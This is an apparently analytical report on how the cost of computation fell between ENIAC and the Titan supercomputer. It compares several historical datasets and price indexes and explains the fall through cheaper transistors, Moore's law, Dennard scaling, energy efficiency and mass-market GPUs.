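Nordhaus found almost no trend in the cost of computation before the Second World War. Even in 1946, a Japanese abacus champion beat the U.S. Army's best electric calculator operator at a contest in Tokyo, finishing an addition task in 75 seconds that took the American 120. Nordhaus's statistical test dates the break in the trend to 1944, though neighboring years fit the data almost as well.

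McCallum's list shows how sudden the change was. The Harvard Mark I, an electromechanical computer of 1944, cost $442,686, about 10% less than ENIAC, but ENIAC was about 180 times as fast.

The next table gives Nordhaus's estimates for each period. His rates are logarithmic, so they are easy to add up over several years but lower than ordinary growth rates. For example, a logarithmic rate of 69% a year means computations per dollar double every year, which is ordinary growth of 100%. The last column converts his rates into ordinary ones.

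| Period | Fall in cost (logarithmic rate per year) | Growth in computations per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | 0.6% a year |
| 1945–1955 | 45% | 57% a year |
| 1955–1965 | 43% | 53% a year |
| 1965–1975 | 36% | 44% a year |
| 1975–1985 | 22% | 24% a year |
| 1985–1995 | 74% | 110% a year |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 84% a year |

Only the accelerations of 1945 and 1985 are statistically clear. Nordhaus could not settle when the slowdown in between began or what caused it.

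Compounding these rates from 1946 to 2006 gives a gain of about 1.8 trillion-fold, which leaves a factor of only about four for the century before ENIAC. The gain is larger than the 719 billion-fold ratio between ENIAC and Titan, even though the period ends six years earlier.

*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) continued the record to 2022 using processor prices and SPEC scores. Its rates are also logarithmic, but in base 10, so a rate of 9% a year for 2005 to 2015 means that computation per dollar grew by 23% a year. At that pace, the gain from 1946 to 2012 would be about 6 trillion-fold, nearly nine times the ratio between ENIAC and Titan. This extension is rough because Coyle and Hampton priced processors, while Nordhaus priced whole computers.

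Part of the gap probably comes from the starting point. Nordhaus fitted a line whose slope changes in 1945 but which has no jump there, so its 1946 value is still close to the cost of mechanical calculators. ENIAC was probably already much cheaper per operation.

### Checking the index

Chaining several tests over a century could introduce errors that grow with each link. To see whether this had happened, Nordhaus had a colleague time simple arithmetic on a Dell personal computer. It did 100 billion multiplications in 60 seconds and a trillion additions in 315 seconds. He put these times into a formula by the roboticist Hans Moravec:

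**computer power = (6 + log2(memory) + word length / 2) / ((7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8)**

The top line is an estimate of how much information each operation handles. Word length is the number of bits in a number. The bottom line is the average time per operation for a program that does seven additions for every multiplication. By this measure, the Dell was 470 billion times as powerful as a person working by hand. The chained index gave a similar figure, 410 billion.

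The two figures agree on computer power, which measures more than speed. With hand times of seven and 80 seconds, the Dell's average operation was about 46 billion times as fast as a person's. Most of the remaining factor of ten presumably comes from the top line of the formula, which accounts for the Dell's memory and longer numbers. MIT FutureTech's ratio doesn't account for either.

Modern benchmarks also give different results. Nordhaus compared two tests on the same 30 personal computers over 11 months. One showed performance per dollar improving by 38% a year, and the other showed 24%. From 1992 to 2002, his own index grew by 62% a year and a popular magazine's benchmark by 52%, both in logarithmic terms. Over ten years, that difference compounds to a factor of 2.7. This is small compared with a trillion, but it makes the first digit of any such total unreliable.

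### Why official price indexes fell more slowly

Government statistics show a much smaller fall in computer prices. The table compares Nordhaus's results with the official and academic indexes he collected. All rates are logarithmic and adjusted for general inflation.

| Price index | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computers and peripherals, U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis | 1969–2004 | 19% |
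| Personal computers and workstations, U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics | 1993–2004 | 31% |
| Semiconductors, U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics | 1990–2004 | 51% |
| Two academic studies of personal computers | 1989–1999 and 1990–1998 | 37–38% |
| Nordhaus, cost of computation | 1969–2005 | 51% |

Statisticians usually adjust computer prices for quality with hedonic regression. They estimate how much buyers pay for each feature, such as memory or disk space, and then calculate how the price of a computer with fixed features changes over time. Nordhaus objected that the official regressions did not include a measure of how fast a computer finished a task. According to Coyle and Hampton, he also rejected the method because the features that determine performance, and the amount each adds to the price, keep changing.

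A second reason is that a computer does much more than compute. In late 2005, Dell sold an $809 desktop computer with a $218 processor. The other $591 covered the disk, case, software and other components, whose prices were probably falling more slowly. Suppose that computation is a quarter of a computer's price and falls by 50% a year, while everything else falls by 10%. An index that weights each part by its share of the price would fall by only 20% a year, close to the official rate for computers.

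The official index for semiconductors, which covers chips without the rest of the computer, fell about as fast as Nordhaus's. Coyle and Hampton found a large gap for chips too. The official index they used fell about 6% a year from 2000 to 2005, while the cost of computation fell 36%. But that index covers "other" semiconductor devices, including wafers and heat sinks, so it may be a poor match for processors.

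The economist R. J. Gordon's hedonic (quality-adjusted) price index for mainframes, the large computers used by businesses, fell 922-fold between 1951 and 1983, according to Shape of Code's *How has the price of a computer changed over time?* Nordhaus's rates imply that the cost of computation fell about 90,000-fold over the same years. Prices in general rose less than fourfold, so inflation cannot explain much of the difference. Nordhaus's rates are the better guide to the cost of arithmetic alone, but Gordon's index better reflects what mainframe buyers gained, because they also paid for tape drives, disks and card readers.

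### Instructions and floating-point operations

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the trend separately for instructions and FLOPs in a 2008 study of what it would take to simulate a human brain on a computer. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) reports that they found a tenfold gain every 5.6 years in instructions per second per dollar and every 7.7 years in FLOP/s per dollar. The uncertainty ranges, 5.3 to 5.9 years and 6.5 to 9.2 years, do not overlap.

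Luke Muehlhauser and Rieber also measured instructions per dollar in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014). They extended an older dataset by Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee to 2014 and found that growth was still exponential. AI Impacts read their graph as showing a gain of 14.2 orders of magnitude in 74 years, or tenfold every 5.2 years.

Over 66 years, a tenfold gain every 5.6 years compounds to about 600 billion-fold, while one every 7.7 years compounds to only 370 million-fold. If the slower rate applied to the whole period from ENIAC to Titan, the published ratio would be about 2,000 times too high.

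Part of the difference is that FLOP/s have grown slightly more slowly than millions of instructions per second (MIPS). Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that FLOP/s rise as MIPS to the power of 0.89, so a tenfold gain in MIPS brings a 7.8-fold gain in FLOP/s. This would lengthen the time for a tenfold improvement from 5.6 to 6.3 years, which explains only a third of the difference.

The rest probably comes from which machines have a measured FLOP/s speed. Sandberg and Bostrom took both series from McCallum's data, using Linpack for FLOP/s, and the first machine with a Linpack result is the CDC 6600 of 1964. Their FLOP/s series therefore misses the fast growth of the first two decades and gives more weight to the slow years before 1985. AI Impacts preferred it to Wikipedia's figures because it thought Sandberg and Bostrom had hundreds of entries from before 1990. That may be true of their instruction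 series, but only five of the 127 machines McCallum lists up to 1982 have a Linpack speed, and two of those have no price.

A direct comparison of Linpack results gives a faster rate. McCallum lists the CDC 6600 at $1 million and 0.48 million FLOP/s, which is $2.1 billion per GFLOP/s, or about $22 billion in 2025 dollars. Titan's $5.51 per GFLOP/s on Linpack is about $7.70 in 2025 dollars. The price fell 2.8 billion-fold in 48 years, or tenfold every 5.1 years. This comparison somewhat favors Titan, which ran a far larger Linpack problem and so could use more of its peak speed. Using peak speeds for both machines, the price fell tenfold every 5.4 years.

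### How much the records share

The instruction series share data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent series would be. Knight's studies supplied many of the early figures for both Nordhaus and McCallum, and Nordhaus took later figures from McCallum. Koh and Magee's dataset came largely from Moravec, and so did much of the data in an earlier version of Nordhaus's study. An error in Knight's or Moravec's figures could therefore affect several series.

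Knight's two papers cover 225 computers from 1944 to 1963 and 63 from 1963 to 1967, and give costs as the seconds of computer time that a dollar would rent. Shape of Code's *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (2016) notes that Knight did not explain where these rents came from, which makes his costs hard to check. Some of McCallum's early prices also seem to be converted rents. For example, the $900,000 he lists for the UNIVAC I is exactly 36 times its monthly rent.

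The series also differ widely on ENIAC's speed. McCallum, following Knight, puts it at 18.2 instructions per second, because Knight's measure counts input and output and penalizes a small memory. Moravec assumes seven additions for every multiplication, which gives 2,000 operations per second because ENIAC would take 4 milliseconds to do all eight. MIT FutureTech's figure is 500. If ENIAC did 2,000 operations per second and nothing else changed, the ratio between ENIAC and Titan would fall from 719 billion to 180 billion.

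AI Impacts also found that the costs on one graph in the earlier version of Nordhaus's study seem to differ from those in other sources by about seven orders of magnitude. Its *Nordhaus hardware price performance dataset* repeats the warning for the underlying data. If every machine's cost is off by the same factor, the growth rates would not be affected, because they depend on the ratios between costs.

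### Wikipedia's table of prices

A widely copied Wikipedia table lists the cheapest hardware of each period and its price in dollars per GFLOP/s. The table below includes some of its rows up to 2012, with growth rates newly calculated from the prices in 2025 dollars.

| Year | Hardware | Dollars per GFLOP/s at the time | In 2025 dollars | Growth in FLOP/s per dollar since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
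| 1945 | ENIAC | 1.265 trillion | 22.6 trillion | |
| 1961 | IBM 7030 | 18.7 billion | 201 billion | 34% a year |
| 1964 | CDC 6600 | 2.3 billion | 23.9 billion | 103% a year |
| 1984 | Cray X-MP/48 | 18.75 million | 58.1 million | 35% a year |
| 1997 | Two Beowulf clusters | 30,000 | 60,168 | 70% a year |
| 2007 | Microwulf | 48.31 | 75.01 | 95% a year |
| 2012 | Desktop computer with four AMD Radeon 7970 GPUs | 0.75 | 1.05 | 135% a year |

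The first four machines were each among the fastest of their time. A Beowulf cluster is a group of ordinary personal computers linked by a network, and Microwulf was one small enough to sit on a desk. The 2012 computer used graphics cards made for video games. Some of the rapid growth after 1984 therefore comes from switching to cheaper kinds of hardware.

The entry for the IBM 7030, also known as Stretch, shows how the table works. The machine cost $7.78 million and did one floating-point multiplication every 2.4 microseconds, or about 417,000 per second. Reaching one GFLOP/s would therefore take 2,400 of these machines:

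**2,400 × $7.78 million = $18.67 billion per GFLOP/s**

Nobody could have bought 2,400 of them, so the total price is an extrapolation, like the price of 10^26 operations on ENIAC. The estimate also uses only the time for multiplications. McCallum instead lists the machine's price as $10.85 million, and *Computer History*, a web page on early machines, gives its speed as 300,000 FLOP/s. Using both figures would nearly double the estimate, to $36 billion.

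The CDC 6600's cost per GFLOP/s is more uncertain. Wikipedia lists a price of about $6.9 million and an assumed speed of 3 million FLOP/s. McCallum lists a price of only $1 million and a Linpack speed of 0.48 million FLOP/s. Depending on which price and speed are combined, the cost ranges from $330 million to $14 billion per GFLOP/s.

AI Impacts called Wikipedia's table "dubious" in 2015. Many entries had no citation, and those given often lacked detail. Its researchers spent about half an hour trying and failing to confirm the newest price, which was less than a tenth of the lowest they could find elsewhere. AI Impacts' *Wikipedia history of GFLOPS costs* (2015) adds that the speeds seem to mix theoretical peaks with measured results and that it is unclear why Wikipedia's editors chose these systems.

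The editors have also changed old entries. In March 2015, AI Impacts counted a fall of 14 orders of magnitude over the table's 54 years. In a copy from November 2017, the rows for 1961 and January 2015 are only 12.3 orders of magnitude apart, so someone had probably replaced or corrected the first row. That copy does not include ENIAC or the CDC 6600. The ENIAC row, added later, divides the Army's contract price by 385 multiplications per second, so it is not an independent check on MIT FutureTech's figure.

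The table also changes precision. It lists the 2012 desktop computer at 75 cents per GFLOP/s, based on a cost of $3,000 and a peak of 4 teraFLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic. The next row lists Sony's PlayStation 4, from 2013, at 22 cents, but in 32-bit arithmetic. The 2012 computer reached 16 teraFLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic, which works out to 19 cents per GFLOP/s. At the same precision, the price rose slightly over the ten months between the two entries, although the table shows a fall of more than two-thirds.

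### What this means for the ENIAC-to-Titan ratio

The table below shows the gain that each record's average rate would produce over 66 years. For Nordhaus, the rate is the average he reports for the period since 1945. The totals were calculated for this report.

| Record | Measure | Time for a tenfold gain | Gain over 66 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT FutureTech, ENIAC to Titan | Operations per dollar | 5.6 years | 719 billion |
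| Nordhaus | Computations per dollar | 5.1 years | 8 trillion |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber | Instructions per second per dollar | 5.2 years | 5 trillion |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Instructions per second per dollar | 5.6 years | 600 billion |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | FLOP/s per dollar, from 1964 | 7.7 years | 370 million |

Apart from the last row, which leaves out the early years, the totals are between 600 billion and 8 trillion. These records therefore support a roughly trillion-fold gain and average growth of 50% to 60% a year. They cannot show whether 719 billion is more accurate than 200 billion or 5 trillion, because a small difference in the rate becomes a large one over 66 years. The uncertainty in Sandberg and Bostrom's rate for instructions is enough to produce totals from 150 billion to nearly 3 trillion.

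The ratio would probably be higher if it used the cheapest hardware of 2012 instead of Titan. Titan cost $3.59 per GFLOP/s of peak speed, almost five times as much as the desktop computer in Wikipedia's table, though part of that paid for the fast network that let its nodes work together. In the 1950s, large machines were better value according to Grosch's law, which held that a computer's performance rose with the square of its cost, so one that cost twice as much did four times the work. Knight's data for business computers fit this rule well. By the early 2000s, small machines were better value. Nordhaus calculated that an IBM supercomputer priced in 2002 cost 34 times as much per unit of speed as a Dell personal computer of 2004. Two years of progress would account for a factor of about three, which still leaves the supercomputer ten times as expensive.

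The records do not support the idea that progress was steady until 2012. Farmer, Gonzales and colleagues tested six series from Koh and Magee's data on computing speed, storage and communication, and rejected a constant exponential rate for all six. Moravec likewise found that growth had sped up in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (1998). MIPS per dollar rose a millionfold between 1940 and 1980, and grew faster after that.

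The rate averaged 51% a year between ENIAC and Titan, but it was much slower in some decades and much faster in others. The 40% a year since Titan is well below the rates of 1985 to 2006 but above the 24% Nordhaus found for 1975 to 1985. The slowdown may have begun before Titan. Coyle and Hampton estimate that the rate for ordinary processors fell by about half after 2005, although the peer-reviewed version of their paper, *21st century progress in computing*, dates the slowdown to 2010.

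The starting date matters even more than the choice of Titan. ENIAC came just after the break in the trend, so the ratio measures progress among electronic computers and leaves out the gain from switching to them. On McCallum's figures, the Harvard Mark I cost about 165 times as much per instruction as ENIAC. Starting from the Mark I, which was only two years older, would raise the ratio from 719 billion to more than 100 trillion.

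## Why operations became cheaper between 1945 and 2012

Titan's peak speed was about 54 trillion times ENIAC's, and Titan cost about 17 times as much in constant dollars. It was faster because it had far more switching devices and each one switched far more often. A switching device turns a current on or off in response to an electrical signal. ENIAC used vacuum tubes for this, and Titan used transistors.

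### Counting the switches

ENIAC had 17,468 tubes, according to a University of Zagreb history page. *Inside Kepler*, an Nvidia presentation (Nyland and Jones, 2012), gives 7.1 billion transistors for the chip in the K20X. Titan had 18,688 of these GPUs. TechPowerUp, a graphics hardware database, lists a clock speed of 732 megahertz for a board that matches the K20X. The table leaves out Titan's ordinary processors, which supplied only a tenth of its peak speed. The ratios were calculated for this report.

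| | ENIAC | Titan | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching devices | 17,468 | 1.3 × 10^14 | 7.6 × 10^9 |
| Clock speed (cycles per second) | 100,000 | 732 million | 7,320 |
| Devices × clock speed | 1.7 × 10^9 | 9.7 × 10^22 | 5.6 × 10^13 |
| Peak speed (FLOP/s) | 500 | 2.7 × 10^16 | 5.4 × 10^13 |
| Price in 2026 dollars | $8.2 million | $136 million | 17 |

Multiplying the number of devices by the clock speed gives the number of chances to switch each second. From ENIAC to the K20X, that number rose by nearly the same factor as peak speed, so both machines needed roughly 3.5 to 4 million chances to switch per operation. ENIAC had few devices and took 200 clock pulses for an average operation. A K20X completes about 1,790 operations per clock cycle, but it has roughly four million transistors for each of those operations.

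The close match is partly luck. Measuring ENIAC's speed as 5,000 additions per second, instead of 500 mixed operations, would make the ratio of peak speeds ten times smaller. Some of ENIAC's tubes were dual triodes, which put two switches in one glass envelope, so it had more switches than tubes. Including Titan's memory would change the comparison even more. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL Supercomputer Named World's Most Powerful* (2012) gives the memory as 710 terabytes. Ordinary computer memory uses one transistor per bit, so counting those 5.7 × 10^15 transistors would make Titan's total about 44 times as large. Even so, the match shows that Titan's speed can be explained without a large third cause, such as a far more efficient way to multiply.

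ENIAC cost $472 per tube, and Titan cost about a ten-thousandth of a cent per GPU transistor, both in 2026 dollars. These figures divide the price of the whole machine by its number of devices, so they are much higher than the price of a bare tube or transistor. The price per device fell 460 million-fold, while clock speed rose 7,320-fold. Multiplying the two gives a gain of about 3.4 trillion-fold, close to the actual gain of 3.3 trillion-fold in peak speed per dollar. Measured in orders of magnitude, cheaper devices account for 69% of the gain and faster clocks for 31%.

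The cost per operation fell less, by a factor of 719 billion, because of the utilization and lifetime that MIT FutureTech assumed for Titan. Electricity raises that factor by 13% because it was a smaller share of Titan's cost than of ENIAC's.

### From tubes to printed circuits

A vacuum tube has a heated metal part that gives off electrons and a wire grid that lets them through or holds them back. The heating takes power whether or not the tube is switching. ENIAC drew about 8.6 watts per tube. It also needed many tubes for each number. An accumulator used 36 for each decimal digit, or about 360 for a ten-digit number.

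The tubes were only part of the expense, because workers also had to connect them. ENIAC had about five million hand-soldered joints, nearly 300 per tube. Doubling the number of tubes would have roughly doubled this labor, so building bigger machines the same way could not have lowered the cost per tube much.

Bell Laboratories invented the transistor in 1947. It controls a current inside a solid piece of semiconductor, a material such as silicon whose conductivity engineers can adjust. Unlike a tube, it needs no heating, and it is much smaller. Computers built with transistors reached the market in large numbers around 1960. At first, manufacturers made the transistors separately and wired them together, so assembly still took labor.

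The integrated circuit removed most of that labor. Manufacturers form many transistors in one piece of silicon, together with the metal lines that connect them. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, reported that computers with integrated circuits already cost less and performed better than those with conventional electronics. He was then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel.

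Integrated circuits were also much more reliable, and a machine like Titan would have been impossible otherwise. One of ENIAC's tubes failed every day or two. If each of Titan's GPU transistors had been as likely to fail as one of those tubes, about 44,000 of them would have broken every second. Moore wrote that whole integrated circuits were already as reliable as the best single transistors.

### Why printing transistors together made each one cheaper

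Chip makers print circuits by photolithography. They coat a thin disk of silicon, called a wafer, with a light-sensitive material and shine light through a patterned mask. They then wash away part of the coating and treat the uncovered silicon. They repeat this with different masks to build up the transistors and wiring layer by layer. One exposure prints every feature in the pattern at once, so a pattern with a million transistors takes hardly longer to expose than one with a thousand.

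A manufacturer can therefore make each transistor cheaper by fitting more of them on a wafer. The limit is yield, the share of finished circuits that work. A single defect can ruin a circuit, and a circuit with more components has more places for one to occur:

**cost per component = cost of making one circuit / (components per circuit × yield)**

Suppose a circuit costs one dollar to make, whatever its size, and each component has a 2% chance of being defective. The table shows how the cost per component first falls and then rises as the number of components increases.

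| Components per circuit | Yield | Cost per component |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 60% | 6.6 cents |
| 50 | 36% | 5.5 cents |
| 100 | 13% | 7.5 cents |

In this invented example, the cost per component is lowest at about 50 components per circuit, which is also where Moore put the minimum in 1965. In a 1995 speech to the optics society SPIE, he recalled that the minimum had been at about ten components in 1962, and that costs "skyrocketed" for larger circuits because yields collapsed. If the chance of a defect in the example falls to one in 1,000, the minimum moves to 1,000 components and each component costs a twentieth as much.

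Moore expected the circuits with the lowest cost per component to reach 1,000 components by 1970, but he forecast only a tenfold fall in that cost. A larger circuit presumably needed more silicon and testing, which the example ignores. The example also exaggerates the yield problem for the small circuits of 1965. Moore wrote that their packages cost far more than the silicon inside them, so manufacturers had little reason to improve yields further. The high cost of packages was also a reason to put more components in each one.

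### Moore's law

Moore's 1965 forecast became known as Moore's law. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew a line through five points showing the number of components in the circuits with the lowest cost per component from 1959 to 1964. The number had doubled about every year, and extending the line to 1975 gave 65,000 components per circuit. In 1975 Moore changed the forecast to a doubling every two years.

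The original law was therefore about cost as well as the number of components. The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* notes that the cost per component fell almost as fast as the number of components rose, so a buyer got about twice as many components for only slightly more money.

Moore checked that 65,000 components would fit on a wafer. Manufacturers could already place transistors two-thousandths of an inch apart, or 250,000 per square inch. A circuit of 65,000 components would take up about a quarter of a square inch, and wafers were an inch or more across.

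At that spacing, the 7.1 billion transistors of a K20X would cover almost 200 square feet, about a tenth of ENIAC's floor space. The actual chip is smaller than one square inch, so by 2012 chip makers had packed transistors at least 28,000 times as densely. The distance between neighboring transistors had shrunk by a factor of about 170.

Chipmakers had also moved to wafers 300 millimeters across, with about 140 times the area of a one-inch wafer. A larger wafer carries more chips through each manufacturing step and wastes a smaller share of its silicon at the edge. Costs fell by less than the increase in area alone would suggest, because larger wafers needed more expensive equipment.

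Yield remained a problem even with much cleaner factories. Nvidia's chip has 15 computing blocks, but the K20X uses only 14. TechPowerUp also lists versions with 12, 13 and 15 blocks' worth of arithmetic units. Switching off some blocks lets a manufacturer sell many defective chips it would otherwise throw away.

The number of components on a chip doubled about every 1.7 years, from Moore's 50 in 1965 to the K20X's 7.1 billion transistors in 2012. This compares a small, cheap circuit with one of the largest chips of its day, but *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (Koomey, Berard and colleagues, 2011) shows a similar doubling time of 1.8 years for microprocessors between 1971 and 2006. The paper also points out that Moore's law was partly self-fulfilling, because engineers treated it as a target. The law only describes how fast costs fell. Smaller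 features, better yields and larger wafers made that pace possible.

### Why smaller transistors were also faster

More transistors on a chip would have been of limited use if the chip overheated. Moore wrote in 1965 that a standard computer squeezed into the volume of its components would "glow brightly". He expected integrated circuits to avoid this because they are flat and easy to cool, and because a smaller circuit could run faster on the same power per unit area.

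In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) worked out the rules for shrinking the MOSFET, a transistor in which the voltage on an electrode called the gate opens or closes a channel for current. They divided all its dimensions and the voltage by the same number, κ. To keep the electric fields in the same proportions, they multiplied the concentration of added atoms in the silicon by κ.

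The table gives the results, with a fivefold reduction as the example.

| Property | Change | If κ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Length, width and voltage | 1/κ | one-fifth |
| Current | 1/κ | one-fifth |
| Capacitance (charge stored per volt) | 1/κ | one-fifth |
| Time to switch | 1/κ | one-fifth |
| Area of a circuit | 1/κ² | 1/25 |
| Power of a circuit | 1/κ² | 1/25 |
| Power per unit area | none | the same |
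| Energy for one switch | 1/κ³ | 1/125 |

A transistor switches by moving charge onto or off the next one. The charge is the capacitance times the voltage. With κ = 5, both fall to a fifth, so the charge falls to 1/25. The current that moves it falls to a fifth, so switching takes a fifth as long. Power is voltage times current, so each circuit uses 1/25 of the power. But 25 new circuits fit in the space of one old one, so a chip of the same size gives off as much heat as before.

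Each of those 25 circuits can also switch five times as often, so the chip can do 125 times as much switching per second with no more area or electricity. If a square inch of finished silicon costs the same to make, making transistors five times smaller in each direction cuts the cost per switch 125-fold.

Dennard and his colleagues tested the rules on two sets of real transistors, one with a gate insulator five times thinner than the other. When they divided the larger transistors' voltages and currents by five, the measurements closely matched those from the smaller ones. They thought the exact match in current was a coincidence, because more accurate measurements showed that electrons moved about 10% less easily in the smaller devices.

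Shrinking a chip's parts sped up its transistors but not its wires. A narrower, thinner wire has more resistance, and its response time stays the same when everything shrinks. Long connections across a chip therefore became slow compared with the transistors at each end.

### Why clock speeds stopped rising

The 1974 paper also identified the problem that later ended this kind of scaling. A transistor that is switched off still leaks a little current. The leakage falls exponentially as the gate voltage drops further below the threshold at which the transistor turns on, and shrinking the transistor doesn't change that relationship. If the leakage falls tenfold for every 0.1 volts below the threshold, then lowering the threshold from 0.4 to 0.2 volts, as the scaling rules require when dimensions halve, raises the leakage a hundredfold.

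Leakage hardly mattered while threshold voltages were high and chips had few transistors. Once chips had hundreds of millions of transistors, it became a large source of heat, and chip makers could no longer keep lowering the voltage. New Space Economy's *The Long Tug of War Between Computing Power and Energy* (2026) dates the end of Dennard scaling to around 2005.

If the voltage stays the same, shrinking transistors to fit twice as many per unit area raises the heat per unit area by about 40%, even at the same clock speed. If the clock speed also rises by 40%, as Dennard's rules would have allowed, the heat doubles. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that Moore's law could not have lasted for decades without Dennard scaling, because chips would eventually have melted. Transistor counts kept rising after 2005, but designers had to give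 up most of the increase in clock speed.

Chipmakers used the extra transistors to do more operations at once. Processors for personal computers went from one core (a unit that runs its own program) to four or eight. GPUs had hundreds or thousands of simpler cores running at modest speeds. Titan's GPUs ran at 732 megahertz, a speed PC processors had passed by 2000. Its ordinary processors ran three times as fast as its GPUs.

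Nyland and Jones give an example of the new trade-off. Nvidia's previous generation of chips ran its arithmetic units at twice the clock speed of the rest of the chip. For the K20X's generation, the company used more units at the lower speed. The logic took up 1.8 times the area but used 10% less power, and the circuits that distribute the clock signal used half as much power as before. The extra area was worthwhile because power had become the tighter limit.

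The 7,320-fold gain in clock speed between ENIAC and Titan was complete years before Titan was built. After about 2005, most of the growth in computing speed had to come from more transistors working in parallel.

### Electricity per operation

ENIAC drew 150 kilowatts and did 500 operations per second, so each operation took 300 joules, enough to run a 100-watt bulb for three seconds. Titan at its peak speed would have done about 3.3 billion operations per joule, 990 billion times as many as ENIAC, or one doubling every 1.7 years. The gain is 640 billion times using the speed and power draw from Titan's Linpack run, and 250 billion times assuming full power draw and MIT FutureTech's 25% utilization.

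Koomey and his colleagues estimated the trend by dividing the number of computations each of many computers could do in an hour at full load by the kilowatt-hours it used. Between 1946 and 2009, computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years on average. At that rate, the gain over 66 years would be about 4.5 trillion-fold, several times the gain from ENIAC to Titan. Part of the difference may come from how speed was measured, because most of the figures were Nordhaus's, and his index counts more than arithmetic.

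Efficiency rose even faster before the integrated circuit. From 1946 to 1958, when nearly all the machines in the sample used tubes, it doubled every 1.35 years. Heat made tubes unreliable, so designers had a strong reason to reduce power. They used smaller tubes, lower currents and less capacitance, which also made the machines faster. The switch to transistors brought another jump. From 1959 to 1961, the most efficient computers on sale did about 100 times as much computation per kilowatt-hour as the least efficient. Progress was slower while computers used separate transistors.

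Koomey told MIT Technology Review (*A New and Improved Moore's Law*, 2011) that this link between speed and efficiency is characteristic of any technology that uses electrons for switching. Moving less charge over a shorter distance takes less time and less energy, whether the switch is a tube or a transistor.

Efficiency grew more slowly than average near the end of the period. According to DNV's *Calculating the Potential of Computing Efficiency*, efficiency at peak output was doubling only about every 2.6 years by around 2000, as the old way of scaling transistors ran into physical limits. Doubling every two and a half years multiplies efficiency 16-fold in a decade, compared with about 100-fold for doubling every year and a half.

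Full-load figures also overstate how efficient computers are in ordinary use. Koomey and his colleagues note that typical business servers ran near full load only 5% to 15% of the time. Similarly, Titan's GPUs drew power while they waited for work.

Electricity made up only a third of ENIAC's cost and a quarter of Titan's, but its share of Titan's cost would have been far larger if efficiency had not improved. At Titan's assumed price of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, the 300 joules ENIAC used per operation would have cost about five millionths of a dollar. At that energy use, an operation in 2012 would have been only about 12 times cheaper than on ENIAC, after inflation, even if the hardware had been free. Cheaper transistors could not have made operations hundreds of billions of times cheaper without a similar fall in the energy used per operation.

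Based on MIT FutureTech's inputs, the hardware cost per operation fell 635 billion-fold and the electricity cost fell by a similar amount, 990 billion-fold. About a factor of four in the electricity figure comes from power becoming cheaper after inflation, since 2 cents in ENIAC's day was worth about 24 cents in 2012.

### From custom computers to mass-market chips

For the first two decades of electronic computing, large machines were usually the cheapest way to calculate, in line with the law that early computer scientist Herb Grosch stated in 1953.

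A plausible reason is that much of a computer's cost did not depend on its speed. Slow and fast machines both needed a power supply, a control unit, a card reader and a staff, so a faster machine spread these costs over more operations. Knight found that the law fit computers from 1951 to 1963 but not those from 1963 to 1967. A later reanalysis of his data confirmed the law only for business computing in the earlier period.

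The microprocessor, an entire processor on one chip, reversed the advantage. Designing a chip and preparing a factory to make it are expensive, but each extra copy is cheap. If a design costs $500 million, a manufacturer that sells 10,000 chips to supercomputer centers must recover $50,000 of that cost from each chip. A manufacturer that sells 50 million chips for personal computers needs to recover only $10 from each.

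Cheap processors first had to become good at scientific arithmetic. *Hardware Trends Impacting Floating-Point Computations In Scientific Applications* (Dongarra, Gunnels and colleagues, 2024) traces this change. Early computers imitated floating-point arithmetic with several fixed-point steps, which was slow. In the 1980s, buyers of personal computers could add a separate floating-point chip such as Intel's 8087. In 1989 Intel built the floating-point unit into its 486 processor, and such units soon became standard. Scientists could then get fast arithmetic from processors whose design costs were spread across millions of office and home users.

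From the 1990s, many laboratories linked these computers into clusters. A cluster divides a problem into pieces, gives one to each computer and passes results between them over a network. It works best when the pieces need little information from each other. Nordhaus's comparison of a supercomputer with a Dell suggests that, after allowing for two years of progress, the Dell was about ten times cheaper for the same speed. A cluster would have kept only part of that saving, because fast networks are expensive and processors lose time waiting for each other.

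Titan followed the same approach. Its ordinary processors were server chips that AMD also sold to many other buyers, although the network was Cray's own.

### From game graphics to science

To draw a frame of a game, a computer must calculate the colors of millions of pixels, and it can work on many of them at once. GPU makers therefore gave their chips many simple arithmetic units and less of the complicated circuitry that helps an ordinary processor run one program quickly. *Recent progress and challenges in exploiting graphics processors in computational fluid dynamics* (Niemeyer and Sung, 2013) credits demand from the video game industry with both the rapid growth in GPU speed and the falling cost. By 2013, the newest GPUs had more than ten times the peak speed of ordinary processors.

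At first, scientists could not easily use that speed. Nvidia's GeForce3 of 2001 let programmers write small programs for the chip, but they had to describe their calculations as graphics. In 2006 Nvidia introduced CUDA, a system for programming GPUs in a language similar to C. In 2008 the Tokyo Institute of Technology added 170 Nvidia GPU servers to its Tsubame supercomputer, a cluster built from AMD processors.

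Physicists who study quarks were among the early users of GPUs for scientific computing. Their calculations, known as lattice QCD, represent space and time as a grid and repeat the same arithmetic at every point, which suits a GPU well. A review, *QCD on GPUs* (Clark 2009; a different Clark estimated the cost of H100 time), describes two groups that built clusters of 128 and 202 GPUs. Both reported a price of around $20 per GFLOP/s, based on speed in real calculations rather than peak speed. Three years later, Titan cost about $14 per GFLOP/s at 25% utilization, though in 64-bit arithmetic.

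One GPU of that generation sustained about 100 GFLOP/s on these problems in 32-bit arithmetic. A rack of IBM's Blue Gene/P, a supercomputer with specially designed chips, sustained about 3,000. Thirty GPUs could therefore match the rack's arithmetic speed, and at Clark's price of $1,200 each they would have cost $36,000. With their host computers they would have drawn about 13.5 kilowatts, compared with 30 for the rack. Clark gave no figure for the rack's price, saying only that it was "a lot". The comparison also leaves out the network needed to make 30 GPUs work on one problem.

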